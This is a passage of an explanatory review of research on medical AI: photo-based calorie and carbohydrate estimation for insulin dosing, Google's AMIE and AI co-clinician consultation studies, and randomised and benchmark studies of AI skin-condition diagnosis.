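Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on calories, but its estimate for a day could still be off by about a quarter in either direction. The conditions were favourable because the food sat on a tray next to a reference card and all the meals came from one kitchen.

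With one photo, Sonnet 5.5 was almost exactly right on average about how much people ate, but only because two large errors cancelled out. It underestimated the food on the tray by 104 kilocalories per meal, and it didn't subtract the average of 103 kilocalories that people left uneaten.

Estimating the calories in the before and after photos separately, then subtracting, worked badly for most models because they reported hundreds of kilocalories for a nearly empty tray. More reasoning didn't help much, except for Haiku 5.5. The models also tended to overestimate on days when people ate little and underestimate on days when they ate a lot, so their estimates seemed biased towards a typical meal.

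Fine-tuning may reduce these errors. Li cites a model trained on photos from the same trial. Its error in estimating the weight of food eaten was 14.2%, compared with 18.6% to 37.9% for the eight general models. *Food-R1* (2026) also reports that a food-trained model estimated calories better than several general VLMs.

### What the errors mean for an insulin dose

Many people with type 1 diabetes calculate their mealtime insulin from the carbohydrate they are about to eat:

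units of insulin = grams of carbohydrate / grams covered by one unit

If one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, a 60-gram meal needs 6 units. Underestimating the carbohydrate leads to too little insulin and high blood sugar, while overestimating it can cause hypoglycaemia, a drop in blood sugar that can become dangerous within hours. According to *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5* (Lian, Lian and colleagues, 2026), errors of up to 10 grams usually matter little, but errors of about 20 grams can significantly affect blood sugar. At 10 grams per unit, the missing sugar in the sweet and sour pork would leave someone about 5 units short.

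Lian and colleagues photographed 150 foods in Singapore and compared carbohydrate estimates from the photos with a dietitian's calculations from weighed portions. ChatGPT-5, a 2025 model, was within 10 grams for 69.3% of the foods. NutriDish, a dedicated app, was within 10 grams for 80.7% of the foods overall but only 65% of mixed meals. The test left out soups, drinks and dishes mixed with sauce. The average item contained only 35 grams of carbohydrate, so larger everyday meals could well produce bigger errors.

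NutriDish combines the two designs. A fine-tuned VLM identifies the food, then ordinary software looks it up in a nutrition database and calculates the total. The user photographs the meal from two angles beside an object of known size and can correct the portions with sliders. In the comparison, ChatGPT-5 received only a meal photo and a one-line request, so the result doesn't show how much of NutriDish's advantage came from its model rather than its better procedure.

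Li's results suggest that the risk remains with current models. If Gemini 3.8 Flash's error range for daily carbohydrates applied to a single 60-gram meal, its estimate could fall between 45 and 88 grams. At 10 grams per unit of insulin, the dose could be from 1.5 units too low to 2.8 units too high. Estimates for single meals probably vary more, since errors partly cancel out over a day. These estimates also used a photo taken after the meal, which someone who injects before eating wouldn't have.

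People's own estimates are often poor as well. *App-based automated meal analysis in adults with type 1 diabetes* cites error rates of 20.9% to 71.0%. In one study of canteen meals, SNAQ, an app that uses a phone's depth sensor, had an average error of 44.3%, while people with diabetes had an error of 71.0%. A photo estimate may therefore be a useful second opinion on an unfamiliar dish, but it isn't accurate enough to set a dose without a check.

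### Follow-up questions that help

The weight of the food is probably the most useful thing a user can add. Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*, gave four chatbots written descriptions of 124 meals, such as 80 grams of wholewheat pasta with 10 grams of olive oil. ChatGPT-5 came within 10 grams of the clinicians' carbohydrate figure for 98.4% of the meals, and the other three did so for 89% to 91%. The meals differed from those in Singapore, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the error with photos comes from judging what is on the plate and how much of it there is.

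Ingredient details also help. Lian and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT-4o's average carbohydrate error fell from 18.1% with moderate detail about the meal to 13.7% with full ingredient details. *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* (2026) describes a system that prompts the user to add any ingredients, then to change any fats, sauces or seasonings. It lists likely options at each step, so the user doesn't have to remember everything.

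In a small test, *SnappyMeal* (2025) found no conclusive evidence that follow-up questions improved the estimates overall. Some answers clearly helped, as when a user explained that the eggplant was fried and the cauliflower steamed. But a vague or mistaken answer could make an estimate worse.

The best question depends on what the user needs to know. To estimate calories, a chatbot should ask about oil, which can add a lot of energy without adding any carbohydrate. To help with an insulin dose, it should first ask how much rice, bread or pasta is in the meal and whether the sauce is sweet. Oil still matters here because fat, like protein, also affects blood sugar after a meal. If the user doesn't know what is in the glaze on the pork, the chatbot should say that the sugar could add tens of grams of carbohydrate and give a range.

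## Google's AMIE: medical consultations with photographs, documents and live video

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system from Google that conducts medical consultations. It asks about symptoms, works out what might be wrong and suggests what to do next. Unlike Purrfessor and RoboDoc, which respond to whatever picture the user uploads, AMIE can also ask for a picture when it needs one.

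The first version of AMIE handled only text. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Google's researchers compared it with primary care doctors on 159 simulated cases, and specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) extends the text system to illnesses that need several visits. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* also lists work in oncology, cardiology and ophthalmology.

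*AMIE gains vision* (Saab and Freyberg, 2025) announced a version of AMIE that reads images and documents during a chat. A version for live video followed in August 2026, three months after Google published results for a related video system called AI co-clinician. All three are research systems, and the developers of AMIE's video version say it isn't ready for use with patients.

### How AMIE decides that it needs a picture

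Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, describe the chat system in detail. It runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an off-the-shelf model, and its software takes each consultation through three phases:

1. In history taking, AMIE asks about symptoms and background, and requests pictures or documents if it needs them.
2. In diagnosis and management, it asks questions that could confirm or rule out the leading possibilities. It then presents five to ten possible conditions, with the evidence for each, and recommends tests or treatment.
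3. In follow-up, it answers questions until the patient understands the plan.

Throughout the chat, AMIE updates notes that the patient doesn't see. A patient profile records symptoms, medical and family history, medicines, and a ranked list of missing information. AMIE also keeps a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions ordered by likelihood. A separate call to Gemini checks whether there is enough information to move to the next phase. If there isn't, AMIE generates a question or an image request to fill one of the gaps.

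In one published example, a woman describes itchy red spots on her hands that get worse at night, and says her husband has started itching too. In its notes, AMIE ranks scabies first, ahead of lice and contact dermatitis, and records that she hasn't sent any pictures. It asks for photos of her hands and waist. The photo she sends shows spots in a line on her hand, as she had described. AMIE upgrades scabies from "suspected" to "probable", then asks whether her husband has a similar rash.

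In this example the uncertainty is a written note, not a calculated probability, so a request for a photo depends on the model detecting that something is missing.

AMIE can also ask for a photo from another angle or in better light, or for an older one that shows how a rash used to look. When an image arrives, the software prompts the model to describe its important features, such as the shape, colour and spread of a rash. Describing these early probably helps later in the conversation, when models tend to draw less on the image.

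The notes can lag behind the conversation. In another example, a woman with fatigue and weight gain provides her blood test results in her first message. Several turns later, AMIE's notes still list thyroid tests as helpful to have. AMIE explains the results, which clearly point to an underactive thyroid, only when she asks about them. A patient who assumed that AMIE had already considered them might not have asked.

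Fixed phases can also be too rigid. Saab and colleagues give the example of a patient who mentions an allergy after AMIE has presented its plan.

### Testing the phases and the conversation

The researchers tested whether the phases and notes helped by comparing AMIE with a plain version of the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had medical instructions but no phases or notes. The consultations were simulated, with Gemini 2.0 Flash also playing the patient and grading the results.

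The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of cases where the correct condition was first on the list, and top-3 accuracy, the share where it was among the first three. An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

| Simulated cases | Top-1, plain model | Top-1, AMIE | Top-3, plain model | Top-3, AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical documents | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
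| Skin photos (PAD-UFES-20 dataset) | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Skin photos (SCIN dataset) | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| ECG tracings (PTB-XL dataset) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

AMIE did better on every set, but its structure couldn't make up for weak image reading. With ECGs, its first suggestion was still wrong in 72% of cases. The structure may also have led AMIE to make things up, which it did in 4% of the conversations about documents and the plain model never did.

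Using one model for all three roles is a weakness, because a grader may miss the kinds of mistakes it would make itself. When the researchers checked the grader against human specialists, its rankings of consultations matched a specialist's about as closely as a second specialist's did, but those consultations contained no images.

The team also tried fine-tuning, the approach used for Purrfessor. Fine-tuning significantly improved diagnosis from ECGs but not from skin photos or documents, so they kept the general model.

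A further experiment compared the diagnoses AMIE reached from images and a full conversation with those the underlying model made from the images alone. AMIE was more accurate on all four datasets, and the gain in top-1 accuracy was especially clear on the PAD-UFES-20 skin photos. Doctors also use what patients tell them to narrow down a diagnosis. A photo of red spots fits many conditions, but fewer of them cause an itch that is worse at night and has spread to the patient's husband.

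Part of the gain may have come from AMIE's phases and notes, which the images-only model also lacked. The experiment didn't test the conversation without the images, so it doesn't show how much the images contributed. This is a serious gap because models can do well on some medical image tests without receiving any images.

### AMIE and doctors on 105 simulated cases

Most of the evidence on AMIE comes from the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a test medical schools use to assess practical skills. A student moves between timed stations. At each one, a trained patient actor presents a complaint from a script, and an examiner scores the student against a checklist.

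Using actors as patients works well for comparing an AI with doctors. Both get the same case, the script sets the correct diagnosis in advance, and nobody is harmed if one of them misses a heart attack. But an actor isn't ill or frightened, and may give a clearer account than a real patient would. The people who write the checklist also decide what counts as a good consultation.

Saab and colleagues moved the examination to a chat window. Their 2025 preprint, which preceded publication in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, describes 105 scenarios built around skin photos, ECGs or documents such as blood test reports. The same actor discussed each scenario once with AMIE and once with one of 19 primary care doctors from Canada and India, in random order and without knowing which was which. That made 210 consultations. (The preprint gives the number of actors as 25 in one place and 20 in another.)

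After each consultation, AMIE or the doctor gave three to ten possible conditions, a management plan and the main findings from the image. Three specialists, such as dermatologists for the skin cases, then rated each consultation, also without knowing who had conducted it.

To make the images matter, the team chose skin photos and ECGs that experts had found hard to label, and specialists checked that neither the image nor the patient's history was enough by itself. The skin photos came from ordinary internet users, so they were probably similar to what people send a chatbot. For half of the ECGs and documents, the actor sent a phone photo of a computer screen. However, the team wrote the histories afterwards to fit the images, and a real patient's history may not fit so neatly.

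AMIE's lists of possible conditions were more accurate than the doctors', whether the researchers counted only the first condition or up to ten. When they analyzed each type of image separately, the advantage was statistically significant for documents but not for skin photos or ECGs. With an average of only 35 scenarios per type, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, it provides much weaker evidence that AMIE is better than doctors at diagnosing a rash from a photo than at using documents, which consist mostly of text and numbers.

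Specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 7 of 9 measures of how it handled images and documents, and on 29 of 32 other measures, including diagnostic accuracy. They also judged its interpretations more accurate for all three types of material. It wasn't significantly more likely than the doctors to report something that wasn't in the image.

Patient actors also preferred AMIE's explanations of the images. In a case of small bumps on a forearm, AMIE summarised what the photos showed and related it to what the patient had said earlier, while the doctor used the photos without commenting on them directly. AMIE's comments let the patient know that the photos had arrived and which features mattered. They also earned points directly, because the rating form Google designed included an item on whether the doctor acknowledged and referred to the image. A doctor who silently drew the right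 conclusion would have scored lower on that item.

### Poor photos and findings that weren't there

When the specialists considered the image quality low, top-3 accuracy fell for both AMIE and the doctors, but it fell significantly less for AMIE.

AMIE and the doctors also reached a correct diagnosis less often when specialists found that they had reported something that wasn't in the image. The doctors' accuracy fell more than AMIE's. Saab and colleagues suggest that AMIE's structured reasoning may help it recover from an early mistake.

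Alternatively, AMIE may have relied more on the conversation. If the patient's answers point strongly to scabies, misreading the photo may not change the diagnosis. That would be useful in practice, but some correct diagnoses wouldn't be based on the image, and the same misreading would put a patient who can't describe the rash well at greater risk.

Saab and colleagues argue against this explanation. They found that accuracy was higher when specialists judged that AMIE or the doctor had used the image appropriately, and they take this as confirmation that AMIE's advantage came partly from the images. But a clear photo of a typical rash is easier both to use appropriately and to diagnose, so appropriate use and accuracy would be correlated even if the images gave AMIE no advantage. Repeating the consultations without the images would be a better test.

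The doctors' results may also understate their ability, because most doctors are more used to seeing patients in person or talking to them by phone or video than to diagnosing them by text chat. Typing also gives an advantage to a system that can write a long, well-organised reply in seconds. Saab and colleagues acknowledge that the chat format may have made the doctors perform worse, and that differences in writing style may have revealed which consultations were AMIE's.

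Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed its authors. The blinded ratings by outside specialists offer some protection against bias, but Google chose the tasks and the rating form. Google hasn't released AMIE's code or exact prompts, citing safety, so independent researchers can't repeat the test on the same system.

### Three agents for a video call

Live video answers the objection about chat windows, since many doctors already see patients that way. It is also harder for an AI, because long silences on a call are confusing and the system has to think while it talks. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, describe how AMIE divides the work among three agents that run on Gemini models:

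- The Talker speaks with the patient. It replies after a pause and stops if the patient interrupts. To keep replies fast, it does little reasoning and receives only the last five seconds of video, along with the whole dialogue and the latest notes from the other two agents.
- The Planner tracks the symptoms, the possible diagnoses and the management plan. It also sets goals for the Talker, such as finding out when a chest pain began or asking the patient to move a shoulder. It updates its notes at most once every ten seconds.
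- The Perception agent examines a longer stretch of video and sound, and keeps a running list of anything medically relevant.

If a patient coughs at the start of the call, the Talker can still mention it five minutes later, when it no longer has that part of the video, because the Perception agent wrote it down. If the Perception agent missed the cough, or recorded pain in the left knee as pain in the right, the Talker would have no footage to check.

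The agents work in parallel, so the Talker doesn't wait for the others. In simulated consultations, the average delay before a reply was 2.6 seconds, compared with 21.4 seconds for the older AI co-clinician design. But the Talker sometimes has to work from slightly outdated notes.

Nagda and colleagues tested the agents on 500 short scenes. Members of the team acted 217 of them, and the other 283 came from videos of real patients on sites such as YouTube. An AI grader scored the responses. The Talker alone got 42%, the Talker with the Perception agent got 58%, and the full system got 59%. On eyelid problems, for example, the score rose from 56% to 91%.

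The Planner contributed more in longer simulated consultations, where the full system scored 87% and the Talker alone scored 71%. Written captions described the simulated patient's physical signs, such as wincing, so these simulations didn't test vision.

AMIE still did poorly on some signs, scoring 3% on nystagmus (rapid, involuntary eye movements), 24% on tremor and 29% on judging the patient's emotional state. It also didn't always act on problems it noticed. In some tests, it registered that the sound was poor but didn't ask the patient to fix it.

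Like ChatGPT's video mode, AMIE speaks in response to what the patient says, not to what happens on camera, so it can't interrupt when someone is doing an examination incorrectly. In one consultation, a patient moved the left knee instead of the right, and AMIE didn't point out the mistake.

### Did video improve the diagnosis?

Nagda and colleagues ran an OSCE with 100 scenarios and three arms (AMIE on video, AMIE in text, and doctors on video), for a total of 300 consultations. Fifteen professional actors played the patients, and ten US primary care doctors took part. Another 20 doctors scored the recordings and transcripts, partly with a 20-point checklist written for each scenario. Some scenarios involved complaints that had already cleared up, to see whether AMIE or the doctors would find a disease that wasn't there.

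| Measure | AMIE on video | Doctors on video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 91% | 77% |
| Correct diagnosis in the first three | 98% | 90% |
| Checklist: history taking | 86% | 78% |
| Checklist: observation and examination | 74% | 47% |
| Checklist: clinical reasoning | 90% | 76% |
| Checklist: treatment planning | 79% | 67% |
| Checklist: communication | 85% | 68% |
| Checklist: overall | 83% | 68% |

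All these differences were statistically significant except the one for the first three diagnoses. Consultations took about nine minutes in both arms, so AMIE's better results didn't come from longer calls. But AMIE did have an advantage after the call, when it wrote several drafts of the form with its diagnoses and plan and combined them. The 91% therefore reflects this extra reasoning as well as the call.

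AMIE's diagnostic accuracy and the quality of its management plans were about the same in the video and text arms. Its overall checklist score was 83% with video and 75% without, and the largest gain was in observation and examination. Even the text version scored 7 points higher than the doctors, who could see and hear the patient, so about half of AMIE's lead on the checklist didn't depend on video.

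Patient actors clearly preferred the video interface. They gave it 88% for ease and convenience, compared with 71% for text, and 90% for feeling that AMIE had fully understood their concerns, compared with 81%. One actor said it was easier to show a painful arm movement than to describe it. Actors preferred text for sensitive subjects if other people might overhear.

Video didn't improve the diagnoses, partly because there was little room for improvement, with the right condition already first on the list in about nine cases out of ten. The scenarios were also workable for a text-only system. An actor could type that the pain was in the lower right of the abdomen, so AMIE didn't need to see the actor point to it. Nagda and colleagues add that in ordinary outpatient care, the patient's history is usually enough to reach the diagnosis, and a physical examination seldom changes it.

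They suggest that video would matter more when what a patient says conflicts with what the video shows, such as when someone names one medicine while holding up the bottle of another. The study didn't focus on such cases. It also left out skin conditions, because its scenarios included only illnesses an actor could convincingly portray. The finding that video added nothing to diagnosis therefore doesn't apply to a rash, which can be very hard to describe. The earlier chat study did include real skin photos, but it had no text-only arm.

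The examination scores also need careful interpretation, because the checklist rewarded physical tests and AMIE guided patients through these far more often than the doctors did. The doctors tended to rely on questions, possibly because they were used to examining people in person. But if AMIE reached the right diagnosis equally often in text, where it couldn't watch any of the tests, many of them probably made no difference to the diagnosis. They can still be worthwhile if they show how severe a problem is. Nagda and colleagues say more research is needed to find out whether the benefit justifies the patient's time and effort.

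### Were the doctors at a disadvantage?

A video call was a fairer test for the doctors than a chat window, but the researchers asked them to turn their cameras off because AMIE had no face. This removed eye contact and facial expressions, which help a doctor gain a patient's trust.

The actors preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining the condition. They preferred the human doctors for building rapport and partnership, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. But the doctors who scored the recordings rated AMIE higher for empathy, at 82% compared with 71% for the human doctors. The human doctors might well have done better on both sets of ratings with cameras on.

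Blinding was also imperfect. AMIE's voice was recognisably synthetic, so actors and evaluators could often tell which consultations it had conducted. This could have biased the ratings in either direction. The diagnosis results are less vulnerable to this bias because each scenario's reference diagnosis was fixed in advance.

### AI co-clinician: a video study in which doctors stayed ahead

In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result for AI. The system they studied, AI co-clinician, has a Talker and a Planner but no separate Perception agent.

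Doctors at two US academic medical centres wrote 20 scenarios in which sights and sounds were important to the diagnosis. Ten trainee doctors played the patients and also scored the consultations. They completed 120 consultations, with 30 using AI co-clinician, 30 using the same system without its Planner, 30 using OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, and 30 split among three experienced doctors.

The table shows scores on checklists written for each case. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care, and red flags are signs of a dangerous condition.

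| Measure | AI co-clinician | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 92% | 92% |
| Communication and counselling | 75% | 92% |
| Treatment steps | 69% | 88% |
| Red flags | 67% | 87% |
| Physical examination | 51% | 73% |

The doctors did better than AI co-clinician in 72 of 140 comparisons, each of one skill in one case. AI co-clinician did better in 19, and they were level in the other 49.

AI co-clinician did far better than OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, which scored 20% on red flags and 18% on physical examination. But GPT-Realtime couldn't take in continuous video, so the researchers let it request single frames instead. The comparison is weak evidence of how well GPT-Realtime would have done in a system built for video consultations. Removing AI co-clinician's Planner lowered its scores on every part of the checklist, which is better evidence that the two-agent design helped.

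AI co-clinician watched a patient use an inhaler, noticed that they hadn't shaken it and were holding it too far from their mouth, and coached them through the correct technique. It also guided a patient who complained of upper back pain through an arm test that revealed a shoulder injury.

Some of AI co-clinician's failures were odd, and others were dangerous. When testing a patient's eye movements, it told the patient to follow its finger, although it has no finger. In a case of depression, it didn't properly screen for self-harm. In a case of pancreatitis, the actor pointed to the area around the navel, but the system took this to mean the upper abdomen and based its next questions on that mistake.

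Shah and colleagues also found that AI co-clinician sometimes reported examination findings that fitted the suspected illness but that it had never observed. It even described sounds that a doctor would need a stethoscope to hear. They call this error "contextual completion", and it is the same kind of error as inventing blisters on a blurry rash. The invented finding can make the suspected diagnosis seem better supported than it is.

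The researchers propose that AI systems label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred. Correct labels would make the error easier to catch, but a model that invents a finding could also label it "observed", so a reviewer would still need a link to the relevant moment in the recording.

### Why the two video studies disagree

Part of the difference may be real progress. AMIE's video version used newer Gemini models and had the Perception agent, which helped a lot in the short test scenes, so it is quite possible that AMIE would have beaten AI co-clinician in a direct comparison.

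But the tests also differed in ways that could have changed the result. Shah and colleagues chose cases in which visual and audible signs were critical, whereas a text-only system could handle many of the cases in the AMIE study. Their three doctors worked at academic centres, while the AMIE study used ten doctors with an average of 4.5 years of experience after training. Doctors scored 73% on physical examination in Shah and colleagues' study and 47% in the AMIE study. These scores come from different checklists, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the human benchmark may have been lower in the AMIE study.

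Nagda and colleagues got the 87% for the full system by running simulated consultations on the 20 AI co-clinician scenarios. The result isn't conclusive, because an AI played the patient, an AI graded the answers and no doctors took part.

Both sets of doctors knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual. Shah and colleagues point out that doctors perform worse in everyday practice when they don't know someone is assessing them. An AI that falls short of a doctor in an OSCE could therefore still match ordinary care, but the AI may also do worse outside the test, so it would be a mistake to rely on this.

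Google's researchers also ran the AI co-clinician study, whose results favoured the doctors. This is slight evidence that Google doesn't publish only flattering results, but it doesn't replace an independent test.

### Which scores to trust

The AI co-clinician study also shows that some OSCE scores are more reliable than others. For ten scenarios, two actors completed and scored every consultation. Shah and colleagues measured how closely the two actors' rankings of the doctors, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime agreed, on a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relationship.

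Agreement was 0.92 for the total score on the case checklist, but only 0.44 for empathy, 0.14 for explaining things clearly and −0.06 for addressing the patient's concerns. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the gap is large enough to suggest that ratings of manner depend heavily on who gives them. The chat and video versions of AMIE both received many favourable ratings of manner, which deserve less weight than the diagnosis results.

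General ratings can also hide dangerous omissions. On these ratings, AI co-clinician scored 73% for its diagnoses and 82% for its management plans, fairly close to the doctors' 84% and 90%. But case checklists showed that it missed red flags and essential treatment steps more often than the doctors did. The researchers noticed that it stayed articulate and professional even when it left out important questions. Doctors became less fluent when they were less sure of a condition, which gave the patient a clue that the AI didn't provide.

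### What real patients have used

Google has tested AMIE with real patients only in text. In a feasibility study at a primary care clinic, 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an appointment. Human supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one under the study's safety rules.

AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 90% of the patients, and the diagnosis was among the first three for 75%. Evaluators who didn't know which diagnoses and management plans were AMIE's and which were the doctors' rated their overall quality as similar. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how AMIE handles a blurry photo, or a video call with bad lighting and a weak connection. Each patient also went on to see a doctor, who could correct any mistakes.

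Shah and colleagues report that patients in this study rated the chatbot's empathy considerably lower than actors had. Real patients may also give an AI less information than they would give a doctor, whereas an actor with a script would give both the same details. Nagda and colleagues cite research in which people described their symptoms less well when they believed they were talking to a chatbot and not a doctor.

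## A randomised study of an AI app for identifying skin conditions

The AMIE studies measured how often a system reaches the right diagnosis. Someone who looks up a rash at home also has to understand the answer and decide what to do. Google researchers studied those two steps in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA Dermatology* in April 2026. Two of the researchers describe it in *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026).

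The 2,345 participants were US residents who had looked for information about a skin concern in the past year, according to Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026). They judged about five cases each, 11,725 in all. The cases weren't their own. Each consisted of photos and a short medical history from a real patient of an online dermatology service, and participants had to imagine that the skin in the photos was theirs. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

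- The first group used whatever they normally would, such as a web search.
- The second used a prototype app that showed three to seven possible conditions on a row of cards. Clicking a card opened textbook pictures and information about symptoms and treatment.
- The third used the same cards, but a panel of dermatologists had supplied the conditions. The researchers call this the "Wizard of Oz" group.

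The app used an AI model to match the photos to possible conditions, and dermatologists had written the information on the cards in advance. The app wasn't a chatbot. It resembles RoboDoc's classifier without the language model, so the results apply only indirectly to a system that can answer questions.

The published percentages for naming a condition, and for naming it correctly, imply this split:

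| Share of case evaluations | Web search | AI suggestions | Dermatologists' suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named no condition | 58.8% | 37.7% | 38.2% |
| Named a wrong condition | 33.4% | 39.5% | 25.6% |
| Named a correct condition | 7.9% | 22.8% | 36.2% |

The AI nearly tripled the share of correct names. It also increased the share of wrong ones, because many more people ventured a guess. Participants with cards were significantly more confident in their guesses and more satisfied with their search. In the AI group, 63% of the names they gave were still wrong, compared with 81% in the web search group. (Lutton (2026), in *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses*, presents the rise from 41.2% to 62.3% as a gain in confidence, but those figures are the shares who named any condition at all.)

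### What the dermatologists' suggestions show

The third group shows roughly how well this app would work if its AI became as accurate as the panel. Participants would name the condition correctly in 36% of cases, a worthwhile gain of another 13 percentage points, but a better model couldn't raise that further. Some people may have seen the right condition on a card and rejected it because the textbook picture showed a more severe case or a different part of the body. Sayres and Liu recommend showing more pictures of each condition. The 36% limit applies to these cards, and presenting the same suggestions another way might raise it.

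Participants improved much less at choosing what to do next, such as trying a home remedy or booking an urgent visit. Those using a web search chose a suitable step in 60% of cases. The dermatologists' suggestions raised this to about 63%, a statistically significant improvement, while the AI's suggestions made no significant difference. In the AI group, 30% of the choices were less urgent than a dermatologist would have advised, compared with 27% in the web search group. If that difference is real, about three more people in every hundred would wait too long or do too little.

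In an interview summarised in HCPLive's *AI Tool Use Betters Understanding of Skincare Issues* (2026), Sayres said that suggestions may need to be more precise before they affect people's decisions. Sayres and Liu also point out that the cards described each condition in general, without accounting for how severe it was in the photo. This second explanation fits the results better, since even the panel's suggestions added only about three points. Someone with eczema can't learn from a general card whether their own patch has become infected. A chatbot could ask about fever, pain or how fast the rash is spreading, but the experiment didn't test one.

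Participants were also judging a stranger's photos, so they couldn't feel an itch or remember when the rash began, and they had less reason to be careful. In an earlier study by Google and Stanford, 110 people in California used a similar app for their own skin problems. The number who could name their condition rose by 260%, although the share who got it right remained low. Clinicians judged the app's suggestions consistent with their own assessment 86% of the time. But every participant saw a clinician straight after using the app, so the study doesn't show what they would have done on their own.

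### Photographs from hospital patients

The model's accuracy still matters, and it can be much lower on hospital cases than on public test photos. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, tested five VLMs on 5,811 cases in which hospital doctors had asked dermatologists for advice. The cases came with 46,405 photos taken between 2014 and 2023. (The abstract calls the collection multi-site, but the methods section describes a single institution, under Yale's oversight.)

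The strongest model was GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025 and is now well out of date. The researchers scored it on samples of each collection by top-3 accuracy:

| Material | GPT-4.1, top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|
| SCIN, photos from internet users | 48.60% |
| DermNet, a public collection | 42.25% |
| Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection | 32.35% |
| Hospital cases, photos only | 24.65% |
| Hospital cases, photos and the referring doctor's note | 38.93% |

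The abstract compares the hospital result only with the 42.25% on DermNet. The drop from Fitzpatrick17k is less than half as large, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the benchmark.

Severe conditions made up 44% of the hospital cases but only about 19% of the public ones, so harder cases probably explain part of the drop. Poor photography may matter less than it seems, because dermatology staff took some of the hospital photos. No dermatologists tried to diagnose the patients from the photos alone, so it is hard to know how bad 24.65% is.

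The doctor's note helped a lot, but some notes already suggested a diagnosis. GPT-4.1 reached 46.61% with those notes and 32.24% with notes that only described the patient. Some notes also led to errors. Of the cases GPT-4.1 had got right from the photos, it got 23% wrong after reading a note with a suggested diagnosis and 33% wrong after reading one without. The rate was up to 84% for SkinGPT-4, a model built for dermatology, but it had diagnosed fewer than 2% of the cases correctly from the photos.

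GPT-4.1 was also poor at identifying which patients needed urgent attention. It detected 36% of severe cases from photos and roughly 55% to 65% with notes. Jiang and colleagues think triage is a more realistic use than diagnosis, but a tool that misses over a third of severe cases isn't safe to use for deciding who can wait.

Dermatologists reviewed a sample of answers from the four open models and found that the wrong ones tended to describe the skin in generic terms, even when their medical statements were sound. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models fail mainly at picking out visual details, not at reasoning. That is plausible, but vague descriptions could also come from poor writing, and the dermatologists didn't review GPT-4.1's answers in this way.

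### Newer models and children's rashes

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) provides the human comparison that the hospital study lacks. The researchers used 78 cases from SCIN, one of the photo collections on which Google tested AMIE. Three dermatologists had labelled each case. For each dermatologist in turn, the researchers combined the other two dermatologists' answers into a reference, then scored both that dermatologist and the AI models against it.

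| Agreement with the other two dermatologists | One dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice matches their combined first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |
| Any suggestion matches any of theirs | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash matched a dermatologist on the stricter measure and did slightly worse on the looser one. More surprisingly, the dermatologists rarely agreed with one another. A phone photo often doesn't contain enough information for anyone to settle the diagnosis.

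The absolute figures are probably too low for ordinary cases, because the 78 cases were harder than the ones the researchers had to leave out. Claude may also have done better than its score suggests, because about a tenth of its diagnoses used wording that the software couldn't match to a SCIN category, and these counted as wrong. All three models gave poorly calibrated confidence ratings, so a user couldn't rely on them to pick out the doubtful answers.

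In a small test on children's rashes, three chatbots did considerably better than GPT-4.1 had done on the hospital cases. In *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis*, Lahut, Erdede and Sezer Yamanel (2026) submitted 15 cases from an Istanbul hospital, once each, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in December 2025. GPT-5.1 named the correct diagnosis as the most likely in 9 cases, Gemini 3 in 12 and Grok 4.1 in 13.

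Besides a photo, the chatbots received a short history and basic laboratory results for each case, from someone who claimed to be a paediatric resident. A parent with a phone would have no blood tests and might get a different kind of answer. On the other hand, the researchers had dropped five cases for being too easy. With 15 cases and one attempt at each, the difference between 12 and 13 is not meaningful, and even the difference between 9 and 13 could be due to chance.

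All three chatbots missed variegate porphyria, a rare metabolic disease. Grok mistook an insect bite for scabies, ChatGPT missed infectious mononucleosis, and Gemini missed ecthyma gangrenosum, an infection that can be a sign of bacteria in the blood. Three paediatricians, who already knew the correct diagnoses, still gave 82% of their ratings for usefulness and safety in the top two of five categories. No doctors attempted the same task, so the test can't show whether a paediatrician would have recognised the porphyria from the same information.

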